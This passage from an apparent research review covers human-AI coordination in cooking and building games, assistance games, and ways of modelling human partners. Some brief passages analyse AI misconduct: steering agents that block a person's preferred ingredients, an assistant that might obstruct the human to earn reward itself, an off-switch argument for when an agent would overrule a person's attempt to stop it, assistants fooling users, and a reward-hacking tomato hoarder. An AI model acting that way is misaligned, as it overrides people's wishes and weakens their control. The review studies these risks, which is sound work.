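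The agents' behaviour fits the two-round example. Level-1 partners usually waited, committing to a recipe after the script in 85.5 percent of games. The level-2 agent learned to go first, which it did in 79.6 percent of games with held-out partners. Agents trained only with scripts went first in 23 to 46 percent, so two cooks often stood waiting for each other. The level-2 agent's games succeeded more often when it led than when it followed (88.7 against 83.1 percent), but the difference was not significant (p = .15). That comparison leaves out games in which nobody put anything on the plate, where mutual waiting would do the most harm.

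In a second game, two players must stand beside a piece of fruit to collect it. The level-2 agent had trained only with adaptive partners, but it succeeded 94 percent of the time with scripted partners that went for only one kind of fruit. An agent that always leads should do badly with partners this stubborn. ConventionPlay, another method from 2026, mixes scripted and adaptive partners in the final stage of training, so it does not rely on agents learning to handle stubborn partners from adaptive ones alone.

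Leading is harder when the partner may be unable to follow. In a larger kitchen with six salads, each partner could make only two. NestRL succeeded in 77 percent of games there, compared with 28 to 41 percent for the earlier designs, though Biswas and colleagues trained those only with scripts. The agent often picked up an ingredient and held it to see whether its partner responded, but this worked less well for recovering from a wrong guess. When the partner couldn't use the first ingredient, the agent changed course 61 percent of the time, and only 21 percent of those games succeeded.

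A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, played in both kitchens without special training. It did better than NestRL in the small one (89 percent) but much worse in the large one (33 percent). Special training seems necessary for discovering what a partner can do, but not for choosing a recipe for others to follow.

Twenty-five people then played ten games with NestRL's agent and ten with PACE, trained in its usual way. They completed 79.6 percent of games with NestRL and 52.0 percent with PACE (p = .024). NestRL's success rate rose over the five games of a round, while PACE's stayed flat (p = .008 for the difference), and people rated NestRL as more adaptive (4.4 against 2.6 out of 7). These results are good evidence for NestRL as a whole, but the study had no PACE agent trained with adaptive partners, so it can't show how much of the gain with people came from the training method. Participants also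 received a bonus for completing all five games of a round, whichever salads they made, so they had good reason to follow a partner who took the lead.

### What people think the agent is doing

Leading works only if the person can tell where the agent is heading. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, a different group from the one behind HSP, model how people judge this. Their level-0 player is a behaviour-cloned human heading for a known goal. Their level-1 player assumes that the agent behaves like that clone, and updates her belief about the agent's goal g after each action:

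B(g | actions so far) ∝ λ(g) · π(a₁|s₁, g) · … · π(a_t|s_t, g).

Here λ(g) is her belief before the agent moves, and π is the clone's probability of each action if g were its goal. Suppose the goal is a star or a triangle, equally likely at first, and a step upwards has probability 0.6 if the goal is the star and 0.2 if it is the triangle. After one such step, her belief that the goal is the star is 0.6 / 0.8 = 75 percent, and after two it is 0.36 / 0.40 = 90 percent.

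In the experiments, a person and an agent moved around a grid and earned points if both reached a star or both reached a triangle without colliding. The clone, a model fitted to the play of people who had been given a goal, predicted 79 percent of new players' moves, compared with 45 percent for a model that always took the shortest path. When the agent's moves were not chosen to make its goal clear, people guessed the goal correctly only 55 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

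Yu, Kasumba and colleagues then trained one agent with the clone and another with the simulated person who forms beliefs. With partners who formed beliefs, the second agent scored 0.77 on average and the first 0.66. With partners who ignored the agent, the second scored 0.58 and the first 0.63. Which agent is better with real people therefore depends on whether they ignore it.

The researchers assigned 400 people to one of five agents for 30 games each. The agent trained with belief-forming partners did best, ahead of the clone-trained agent (p < .0001) and of agents trained by self-play, fictitious co-play and MEP. In one layout, this agent immediately moved upwards to signal that its goal was the star, and 10 of 12 people went to the star. The self-play agent's first move gave no clear sign of its goal, and only 5 of 13 people ended up at the same goal as the agent. Allowing for people's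 beliefs about the agent also raised the accuracy of predictions of their moves from 61 to 73 percent, which suggests that people did not ignore the agent.

In the model, people interpret the agent the same way throughout. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues acknowledge that this may change with long exposure, as people learn that a particular agent's first step upwards means the star.

### Steering a partner

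An agent that knows how people respond to its actions can also change what they do. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to do this in the game Overcooked using only recordings of people playing with each other. Offline reinforcement learning estimates the value of actions from a fixed set of recordings, without new play.

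In one kitchen, a soup earned double if the human delivered it. No recording showed a player successfully prompting another to deliver, but some showed a player putting a plate on a counter, and others a player picking up a plate that happened to be nearby. The learning algorithm can connect the two kinds of recording because it passes value backwards from delivering the soup to picking up the plate, and from there to putting the plate down. The trained agent put a plate beside its partner and went off for ingredients, and the partner dropped her onion to serve the soup.

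In another task, soups made only of tomatoes gave double the reward, but the partner didn't know this. Here the agent also inferred the partner's current strategy from her recent moves. It blocked her way to the onions while she seemed to be heading for them, and went back to its own work once she turned to the tomatoes.

Ten people tested the agents, which scored higher than agents that imitated the recordings. In the tomato task, all the agents scored about the same with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, so the advantage with people probably came from changing what those people did. Hong and colleagues also report that teams scored much more in the last 100 timesteps of a game than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because every game starts with empty pots and people improve with practice.

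### When the habit may be a preference

Some influence is unavoidable. If each cook waits for the other to choose, nothing gets made, and whoever moves first shapes what the other does. Steering can also help the person being steered. The partner in the tomato task didn't know about the double reward, and if she wanted points, she would presumably have been glad to learn of it. Hong and colleagues compare an agent that helps in this way to a coach.

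They also warn that influence can harm people as well as help them, because an agent that is wrong about what people value will push them towards the wrong thing. Their example is recommender systems, which can waste people's time and increase polarisation. In the kitchen with the faraway tomatoes, onion soup earns points faster, so an agent that had learned to influence people to raise the score would have a reason to block the tomatoes. The person who likes tomatoes would then cook onions, and this would count as a success under the scoring.

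Suppose a cook's habit loses the team 5 points per soup, but is worth 15 points to her if it is a real preference. Steering her out of it gains 5 points if the habit is a mistake and loses a net 10 if it is a preference. If her preference counts equally with the score, steering is worthwhile only when the probability of a mistake is above two thirds. Armstrong and Mindermann's results imply that this probability can't be inferred from her past behaviour without further assumptions. An agent trained on the task reward doesn't need the probability, because it gives her preference no weight.

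The method of steering matters too, because it affects what the agent can learn about its partner. If the agent puts a plate on the counter and the cook keeps ignoring it, the agent has some evidence about what she wants. If it blocks her way to the onions, she will use tomatoes whether she likes them or not, so the agent also loses the chance to find out that it was wrong.

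## Whether the agent should serve the task or the person's own goal

An agent could give all the weight to a cook's own preference instead of steering her towards more points. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but it depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and has to learn more about it by watching and working with the human.

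The robot always aims to get the human as much reward as possible, and it learns θ, the parameters of her reward function, to work out how. It doesn't adopt her desires as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that "we don't want the robot to want coffee", even when it has learned from watching her in the mornings that she does.

### Two objectives with the same hidden reward

HSP also gives the human a reward that the agent can't see, so the two approaches are easy to confuse. Write R_w for the hidden reward in both cases, π_A for the agent's policy and π_H for the human's. Training chooses π_A to maximise

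E[J(π_A, π_H | R_t)] in HSP, and

E[J(π_A, π_H | R_w)] in an assistance game.

Both objectives average over the hidden rewards that people might have, and in both the human acts on R_w. HSP's agent maximises the task reward, so it has to predict what its partner will do but doesn't need to know why. In an assistance game, the agent maximises R_w itself, so it has to work out what the human wants.

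In a cooking game with one pot, a team can deliver either 15 onion soups or 12 tomato soups. Every soup earns 20 points, but the human cook values a tomato soup at 50 and an onion soup at 10. If she puts a tomato in the pot first, an agent that serves the task and an agent that serves her goal will both bring more tomatoes. The task-serving agent does so because she is going to cook tomato soup anyway, and the person-serving agent does so because she prefers it.

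The two agents behave differently if the agent reaches the empty pot first. The task-serving agent puts in an onion. The cook would rather finish an onion soup than have none, so she helps finish it. The team scores 300 points, and the soups are worth 150 to her. The person-serving agent fetches a tomato instead. The team scores only 240 points, but the soups are worth 600 to her.

The gap is wider with a partner who doesn't care about soup and gets a reward of 1 for every timestep in which she blocks the agent's way. An agent serving the task looks for another route, while an agent serving her goal does best to walk up to her and stay stuck, which gives her 400 over a full game. HSP's agent learns to get soup made despite training partners who are rewarded for ruining it, whereas an agent serving such a partner's reward would hand her the wrong ingredient.

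Whether that is absurd depends on whether anyone is waiting to eat the soup. If nobody is, the cook may as well do what she enjoys. If customers are waiting, the assistance game leaves them out, because it counts only one person's reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending the game to several people with competing goals, but leave this to others. Probably the best argument for serving the task reward is that it can represent the interests of people who aren't in the kitchen.

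### Why the person may act differently

An assistance game also changes what the human should do. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office supplies and a robot then makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A person working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that assumes she is maximizing the value of her own work infers that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 on average, and makes 90 more paperclips. The total is worth 92 × 0.51 = 46.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own work and gains about 4 overall.

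A robot that assumes people act as if nobody were watching can misread someone who is trying to teach it. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve these games, which also works when the human isn't perfectly rational. In their larger games, the simulated human taught the robot, and the robot earned more for her when it treated her actions as teaching.

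### Helping to build a house

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* raised the number to over 10⁴⁰⁰ with a building task based on the video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant work in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, with each cell holding one of ten types of block, including air. The goal is a house that only the person can see. Both players gain 1 point when placing or breaking a block brings the grid closer to the goal, and lose 1 point when it takes the grid further away.

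The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a simulated human that imitated recorded players. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. An assistant that doesn't know the goal mostly places wrong blocks, and its reward is noisy because the human's successes and failures also count towards it, so early in training it mainly learns to leave blocks alone. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little. But the researchers warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might then get more reward by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

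Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess by combining a neural network with a tree search. The network reads the history of the game and gives four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the reward still to come
- the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house
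- a probability for each action the human might take next.

To choose an action, the program tries out possible futures. It picks an assistant action, samples a human action from its predictions and works out the new grid. It then estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals:

R̂ = Σ_θ p(θ | h′) · R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where a_H and a_R are the two actions and h′ is the history with those actions added. After many trials, it favours the action that the search tried most often. Training moves the network's action probabilities towards the results of the search, and its predictions towards the true goal and what the human did.

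Suppose the network predicts a 70 percent chance that an empty place should hold wood. Placing wood there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40 percent, the expected reward would be −0.2, so the assistant would do better to wait or do something that requires little knowledge of the goal, such as digging the foundation.

With the same simulated human, the new assistant built 27 percent of the house, compared with 7 percent for the best version of PPO. The human placed or broke 158 blocks, compared with 200 when building alone, and the two together built more of the house than the human did alone. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the advantage doesn't come from extra computation during play.

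### Choosing the simulated human

The researchers then compared eight models of human behaviour. Two simply pursue the reward. Three are clones based on 18 recorded sessions with five people, who built alone in half the sessions and with a skilled human helper in the rest. The other three use piKL, which starts from a clone's behaviour and then searches for actions that earn reward. The table shows how four of the models performed when building alone, including the clone and the piKL model based on all the recordings. Lower cross-entropy is better.

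| Human model | Cross-entropy | House built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| People | – | 80% |

The clone predicts best, but its small errors add up and it builds half as much as a person in ten minutes. The piKL model predicts nearly as well and builds about as fast as a person, partly because the researchers adjusted how closely it follows the clone.

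The researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL models seemed to do best overall, and those trained with the reward-only models did worst. The reward-only models have the right goal and differ from a person only in how they pursue it, so this result is good evidence that training should include human errors. It isn't conclusive, because six of the eight test partners were based on the same recordings, which favours assistants trained with models of that kind.

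Sixteen people then tested the assistant trained with the combined piKL model. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in varying order: alone, with this assistant, with one trained to imitate a human helper, and with a skilled human helper. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with this assistant than alone (one-sided p < .05). They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections, since it would break several other wrong blocks after a person broke one or two.

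The study shows that an agent can infer a very complicated goal from someone's actions and be useful. But it doesn't test a conflict between the task and the person's own goal, because the researchers gave every participant a house to copy, so the two were the same. Known goals also made it possible for the network to learn to tell errors from wishes. In training, the correct answer was always the house the simulated human was trying to build, so the network could learn that some misplaced blocks were mistakes. When a person is building whatever she likes, nobody can supply that answer, and it can't be determined from her behaviour alone.

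### Assistance games since then

An assistant that is trying to help can still be impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot that take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. To build shape A, the person must put the next block at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and another on top, placed in either order.

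Suppose the robot starts out 70 percent sure that she wants B, and she puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted A would always do that, and someone who wanted B would do it half of the time, so the probability of A becomes

0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 46 percent.

The robot still assigns B the higher probability and completes it. If she puts the block on top instead, the robot assigns B probability 1. Whenever the robot starts with a probability above two-thirds for B, a person who wants A can't get A.

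Lazarski and Fisac propose that the robot should assume people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would then put the block on top to make that clear, so the robot can take a block at the side to mean A, and the person can get either shape. But if people ignore the robot and just build, half of those who want B will start at the side and get A. The robot is then wrong in 35 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent if it had always built B. Lazarski and Fisac argue that the robot is still more responsive to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome.

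Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study repeated games in which the human's preference can change between rounds. They give the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee for such games. Over a long enough game, the human and assistant together earn at least about 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists believe. But the guarantee requires the human to follow a particular learning algorithm and the assistant to see the reward after every round. The result is therefore better evidence of how hard the problem is than of how well an assistant would do with a real cook.

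Other researchers have applied the idea to conversation, where the hidden goal is what the user wants from a chatbot. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats clarifying questions as moves in an assistance game. It tests the assistant with a simulated user that differs from the user model the assistant plans with. This is sensible because a real user would differ from that model too.

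*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that assistants trained on a simulated user's own ratings did better than assistants trained on ratings from an outside judge. *AssistanceZero* had suggested using an outside judge because the judge would still give a low score to an assistant that fooled the user. The risk of fooling the user remains, since a user can be satisfied with an answer that doesn't give her what she needs.

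### When the players' payoffs differ

A person may also care how well the other player does. Psychologists call the way she weighs her own payoff against someone else's her social value orientation. In a simple version, she maximises

U = (1 − w) · own payoff + w · other's payoff,

where w is 0 for someone who cares only about herself and 1 for someone who cares only about the other player. In a common-payoff game, both payoffs equal R, so U = (1 − w)R + wR = R. A selfish cook and a generous one then want exactly the same thing, and varying w would add nothing to a training pool. Spite is an exception. A cook who values only the difference between her payoff and her partner's always gets R − R = 0, so she has no reason to cook.

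When the two players' payoffs differ, w, the weight a person puts on the partner's payoff, can determine what that person does. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) uses the prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets −2. With a partner who cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 to the player and defecting is worth 4(1 − w) − 2w = 4 − 6w. With a partner who defects, cooperating is worth −2(1 − w) + 4w = 6w − 2 and defecting is worth 0. In both cases, cooperating is better when w is above one third.

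Baker trained agents with random weights of this kind, redrawn for each game. The agents saw the weights only with added noise, so they often had to judge from behaviour whether another player was a friend. In the test, every agent was selfish and knew it. Agents trained without the random weights always defected, while those trained with them learned to cooperate with each other. The agents that learned to cooperate also defected more against a player who always defected than against one who always cooperated. In three-player games, they usually took account of how a player had treated others.

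In the test, each of these agents pursues its own payoff, so none of them serves a task or a person. But Baker gives a reason to be wary of training agents that only cooperate with people. Some people will be uncooperative, and nobody can predict how an agent that has only encountered cooperation will respond to them.

An agent's own objective could weight the task reward against the person's in the same way, as (1 − w)R_t + wR_w. HSP sets w to 0 and an assistance game sets it to 1. In the kitchen with one pot, the agent would choose tomatoes at any w above 0.12. With the cook who enjoys blocking, it would let itself get stuck only at w above one third, assuming it could otherwise deliver ten soups. A weight between these two values would therefore respect the person's taste in soup without giving in to the blocking. However, her wishes and the game's points need a common scale, and her choices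 alone don't reveal how strong her preferences are.

### Learning from a population with its own goals

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, study partners who adapt and have private payoffs. They measure the agent's success by its partner's payoff, so the agent's objective is to serve the person's own goal. They assume that each member of a population learns well enough that no single fixed action would have earned that member much more, and that any two members do nearly as well together as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both.

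These assumptions aren't enough for a new agent to cooperate straight away, because the population may rely on an arbitrary signal, like a secret handshake. The agent therefore learns from recordings of members playing with each other. The number of recordings needed to copy them for a whole game could grow exponentially with the game's length. Loftin and colleagues show that the agent can instead copy them for the first k rounds, then commit to a strategy that makes the resulting arrangement, or something better, attractive to its partner. With two actions, the main factor in their bound on the number of recordings needed is 2^(2(k+1)), which is 4,096 for 5 rounds and about 5 × 10³⁰ for 50.

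However, the recordings have to include each player's true payoffs, which behaviour can't reveal. The standard of success can also be low. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect, so an agent still counts as successful if its partner gets no more than the payoff from mutual defection.

### When an error looks like a wish

Suppose a cook prefers tomato soup but makes onion soup because she wrongly believes the tomato box is empty. An agent that infers she prefers onion soup will help her make it. This mistake doesn't hurt the task score, because onion soup earns points faster. But an agent meant to serve the cook's own goal fails to do so, because she values each onion soup at 10 and each tomato soup at 50.

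Both agents can mishandle an error that slows the team down. If a cook walks the long way round because she thinks it is shorter, a hint could save time. HSP's agent may never learn to give one, because a training partner with a hidden reward for the long route has no reason to act on it. A person-serving agent that thinks she enjoys the walk may even keep the long route clear for her, which loses points and wastes her time.

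When only the cook is affected, her own reward still seems the better aim, because points are worth having only if somebody wants them. But the agent needs a realistic model of her mistakes and a way to check its guess about what she wants, such as asking her or putting a tomato within reach to see whether she uses it. The task reward is safer if the agent has neither, or if other people depend on the soup.

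The opposite mistake, treating a wish as an error, can make an agent ignore the person's objections. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes the off-switch game, an argument that a robot unsure what a person wants has a reason to let her switch it off, because her decision is evidence about what she wants. Suppose the agent thinks its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If she can stop the plan and always decides correctly, the average is 6. If she decides wrongly with probability q, the average is 6 − 10q, so the agent does better to overrule her once q is above 40 percent. An agent that treats too many of her wishes as mistakes will estimate q to be above that threshold.

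An agent that serves the task doesn't have even this reason to let the person stop it, unless it earns points for stopping. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* also argues that an agent needs more than an inferred preference to have a mandate to act. An agent may be nearly certain that a cook prefers tomatoes, but that doesn't mean she has asked it to throw away her onions.

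## Choosing the range of partners to train with

An agent's training averages over P_H, the distribution of people it will meet, whether the agent serves the task or the person. P_H is unknown, so researchers have to choose a substitute. HSP draws event weights from short lists in which every value is equally likely, although people's preferences are unlikely to be distributed that way. Other researchers learn the range of partners from recorded games, have a language model describe likely players, or vary the kitchen without changing the partners' goals.

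### Learning a range of players from recordings

A behaviour-cloned model blends many recorded players into one. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead use a generative model that keeps the players distinct and can produce new players similar to those in its data. They call the method GAMMA.

The model consists of two networks that train together. The encoder reads a recorded game and sums up one player's style in a vector z of 16 numbers. The decoder receives z and the player's history up to that moment, and predicts the player's next action. Training maximises

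E[Σ_t log p(a_t | z, history)] − β · KL(q(z | game), N(0, I)),

where q(z | game) is the encoder's estimate of z and N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second, weighted by β, keeps the estimates close to the normal distribution, so that a z drawn from it at random should give a plausible player.

During training, Liang and colleagues draw a new z for each game and keep it fixed throughout, so each z represents one person with consistent habits, as in Laidlaw and Dragan's model. The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize its average score with these partners. The method doesn't label a style as a taste, a habit or a lack of skill, so the researcher doesn't have to decide which it is.

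The recordings can come from simulated players or from people. Liang and colleagues generated 100,000 games between members of an existing pool, but had only 12 to 17 human games per standard kitchen. They also combined the two sources by training the model on simulated games, adjusting its decoder with human games, and running the human games through the encoder to find their average encoding, z̄. They then drew the agent's partners from N(z̄, I), which is centred on the human players instead of the pool.

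Eighty people tested the agents in one-minute games in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a version of it with both onions and tomatoes, where a wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. The table gives average scores for agents that trained directly with a pool or a clone and for agents that trained with a generative model of the same data. CoMeDi adds partners to a pool one at a time and rewards each new one for working well with itself but badly with the partners already there.

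| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generative model | Two ingredients, direct | Two ingredients, generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP pool and human recordings | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

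The generative model helped in seven of the eight direct comparisons, and it helped most when the underlying pool was poor. The gain with MEP in Counter Circuit was not significant (p = .64). The combined method came first in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues report that it beat the most competitive earlier methods by 60 and 43 percent, but it beat the best earlier score in each kitchen by 20 and 9 percent, and the 9 percent lead is not significant (p = .43). Some of their other p-values are as small as 10⁻¹¹³, which is hardly possible with 80 people playing each agent once. The analysis probably treated several observations from the same person as independent, so the smaller differences warrant some caution.

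The kitchen with two ingredients is more interesting because people can choose what to cook. There, the agent trained with an ordinary clone scored 85, well above the agents trained with any of the three simulated pools. Strouse and colleagues had found the opposite in kitchens with a single recipe. Recordings of people show which soups they make and how they make them, and a pool trained on the task reward may not contain that information.

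A partner who makes onion soup and one who makes tomato soup can leave a pot that neither can rescue, so CoMeDi's safeguard against partners that sabotage each other kept them out of the same pool. As a result, the agent never learned to use tomatoes. GAMMA, a generative model of that pool, didn't learn to either, because it interpolates between the players in its data and none of them used tomatoes.

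HSP's pool was an obvious source to add, but Liang and colleagues left HSP out of the comparison, even though they built their software on its code. We therefore don't know whether a generative model of biased partners would beat one of MEP partners.

Adjusting a whole model to a small human dataset also risks hurting its performance. In an earlier round of tests, Liang and colleagues adjusted the whole model to human games instead of only the decoder. The agent scored 92 with people in Counter Circuit but only 34 in the two-ingredient kitchen, where adjusting the decoder alone gave 104. They attribute the low score to the small number of recordings from that kitchen. In later simulations, a larger penalty β largely fixed the problem.

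### Staying close to how people play

Another way to use recordings is to start from a clone and let it improve, but charge it for moving away from what people do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced this method, piKL, two years before the work on planning budgets. (*AssistanceZero* later used it to simulate people building houses.) Each player maximises

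U(π) = u(π) − λ · KL(π, τ).

Here u(π) is the player's expected reward, τ is the behaviour-cloned policy, called the anchor, and λ is the weight of the penalty. For a single decision in which action a is worth Q(a), setting the derivative to zero gives Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) = constant, and therefore

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

If the anchor gives every action the same probability, this is Boltzmann rationality with a precision of 1/λ. If the anchor is a behavioural clone, the exponential adjusts the clone's estimate of how people usually act.

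Suppose a clone takes tomatoes 73 percent of the time and onions otherwise, and an onion is worth 1 point more in the game.

| Weight λ | Chance of taking tomatoes |
|---|---|
| Very large | 73% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| Close to 0 | 0% |

A large weight reproduces the clone, and a small one gives a player that only maximises points. An intermediate weight is useful because clones tend to play worse than the people they copy. In chess, a clone of players rated between 1900 and 1999 predicted 53.2 percent of such players' moves. Jacob and colleagues added a tree search that has much the same effect as the penalty, which raised the figure to 54.3 percent in chess and from 57.8 to 58.5 percent in Go. With suitable settings, the searching player also won more than 85 percent of its games against the plain clone.

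The gain was smaller for weaker players. For chess players rated around 1100, prediction improved only from 51.1 to 51.3 percent. Most participants in the Overcooked studies are beginners, so search will add less to a model of them if the pattern carries over.

The method also provides no way to separate a clone's errors from a person's. Suppose a clone takes a detour 90 percent of the time because the recorded players did, and the detour loses 5 points. The adjusted model still takes it 77 percent of the time with a weight of 5, but only 6 percent of the time with a weight of 1. At the lower weight, the agent gets little practice with a habit that nearly everyone has. Choosing a weight therefore requires assuming how much of the clone's poor play reflects how people play.

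Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory but need to support one another's moves to make progress. The no-press version allows no talking. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single weight λ with a distribution. Each value of λ represents a type of player, from people who stick closely to human habits to people who mostly calculate. During planning, every player draws a type at random. The agent then plays as a type with a low λ, but assumes that the other players don't know this.

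In a 200-game Diplomacy tournament with 62 people, each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. Two versions of the agent had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games, and ranked first and third in a rating that allows for the strength of opponents. An earlier program, trained by self-play without human data, had done very well with copies of itself but poorly among human-like players. But Diplomacy isn't a common-payoff game, and winning partly means outplaying people.

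Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, apply the idea to Hanabi, where all players share the score. They use the penalty at three points. They first build simulated people with several weights on the penalty, to represent different levels of skill. They then train a best response to these simulated people, but the agent takes the action with the highest Q + λ log τ rather than the highest value Q, so when two actions are about equally good, it picks the one people would expect. During play, a search that stays close to this policy corrects severe mistakes.

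Penalising the agent as well as its partners addresses a problem that remains even with better human models. A clone responds more or less arbitrarily to actions no person ever took, so an agent that trains with it for millions of steps may find odd actions that happen to make the clone play better but would only confuse a person.

The clone scored 19.7 out of 25 when paired with itself. The simulated people scored between 21.8 and 22.7, depending on the weight, and between 23.0 and 23.3 with the trained agent. Hu and colleagues report that their agent did better with a varied group of people it had never met than human experts did. It also did better than an ordinary best response to a clone when experts played repeatedly with both agents. These results are among the best with people in any cooperative game, but they depended on a large body of recorded play. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination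 Challenge*, a 2025 Hanabi benchmark whose test partners also come from a large human dataset, calls for methods that need only limited data.

The range of players is also narrow. Even the weakest of Hu and colleagues' simulated people scored two points more than the clone, so they vary only from good to very good. They all pursue the same reward and start from the same anchor. If one recorded cook in ten always makes tomato soup and the other nine never do, the anchor may take tomatoes 10 percent of the time, and no value of λ will reproduce the two kinds of cook. A separate anchor for each of GAMMA's styles might solve this, though it would need enough recordings to learn the styles.

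### Partners written by a language model

Many tasks have no recordings, so *PopGen* uses a language model's general knowledge of how people behave. The model reads a description of the game and writes short descriptions of possible players, such as an "onion-to-pot master". It produces about twice as many descriptions as needed, then merges them and keeps the best.

The language model turns each description into a short program that picks the player's actions. The same model then reviews the program's play from several starting positions and answers yes or no to whether it behaves as described. The share of yes answers is called adherence. If adherence is too low, another model explains what went wrong and the first one tries again, up to five times. The agent then trains with the finished programs by reinforcement learning.

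The researchers tested this in four games with hand-scripted partners that they kept hidden from the language models. In Overcooked, the agent trained with the programs averaged 121 points, compared with 86 for CoMeDi, 63 for self-play, 41 for fictitious co-play and 34 for MEP. The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 59 for the highest-scoring method. CoMeDi did better with two of the four test partners, both of which served soup but never fetched an onion.

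The rival methods seem to have been unusually weak in this kitchen. When the researchers paired each of 20 self-play policies with itself, serving soup made up about 0 percent of what the pairs did. Self-play normally produces agents that cook quickly with themselves but struggle with new partners, so these policies probably needed more training. The final agents trained for 4 million steps, compared with 100 million in HSP. Programs don't need training, which helps when time is short, but the comparison doesn't show that they would beat a well-trained pool.

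The experiments had no human participants, and the researchers write that a human study is still necessary. They also didn't compare their method with HSP. The test partners were cooks who only filled pots or only served, much like the specialists a language model would generate, so the study has the same weakness as HSP's own tests with scripted partners.

### When a stated reward misses the behaviour

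One experiment in *PopGen* is directly relevant to hidden rewards. It turned each description into a partner in two ways. In the first, the language model wrote the program that chooses the partner's actions. In the second, it wrote a reward function, and a neural network was trained to maximise it. Each method got up to five attempts.

| Game | Adherence of programs | Adherence of reward-trained partners |
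|---|---|---|
| Collecting food together | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Hunting prey | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Overcooked | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.43 |

The agents that trained with the programs also scored higher with new partners in all four games. Writing a program took about 8 seconds, while training a partner on a reward took about 48 minutes.

A reward specifies what earns points, and training finds the behaviour that earns them. Suppose a researcher wants a cook who likes making tomato soup and rewards the cook for taking tomatoes from the dispenser. The cook can earn that reward by repeatedly taking a tomato and putting it on the counter, without ever cooking. At HSP's highest weight, she earns as much for each tomato she takes as the team earns for a finished soup. An agent trained with her would learn to work around a cluttered counter, which would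 be of little help to a partner who wants tomato soup.

Yu and colleagues prove that every non-adaptive policy has a matching hidden reward, but they construct that reward from the policy's own action probabilities, so a researcher would need the finished behaviour to write it down. A researcher who starts with only an idea of a person may still write a reward that doesn't capture the idea, or the reward might not produce the intended behaviour.

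This result is less of a problem for HSP than for researchers who want a particular kind of partner. HSP draws its rewards at random and doesn't aim for any particular behaviour, so a tomato hoarder is just another unusual cook in the pool. But a pool drawn from rewards for liking tomatoes may contain few partners that act like tomato-lovers, and a researcher should check by watching them play.

The measurement has limits too. The same language model, which can also read images, wrote the programs and judged their games, and nobody reports comparing its judgments with human ones. An adherence of 0.66 means that about a third of the programs' games didn't match the description.

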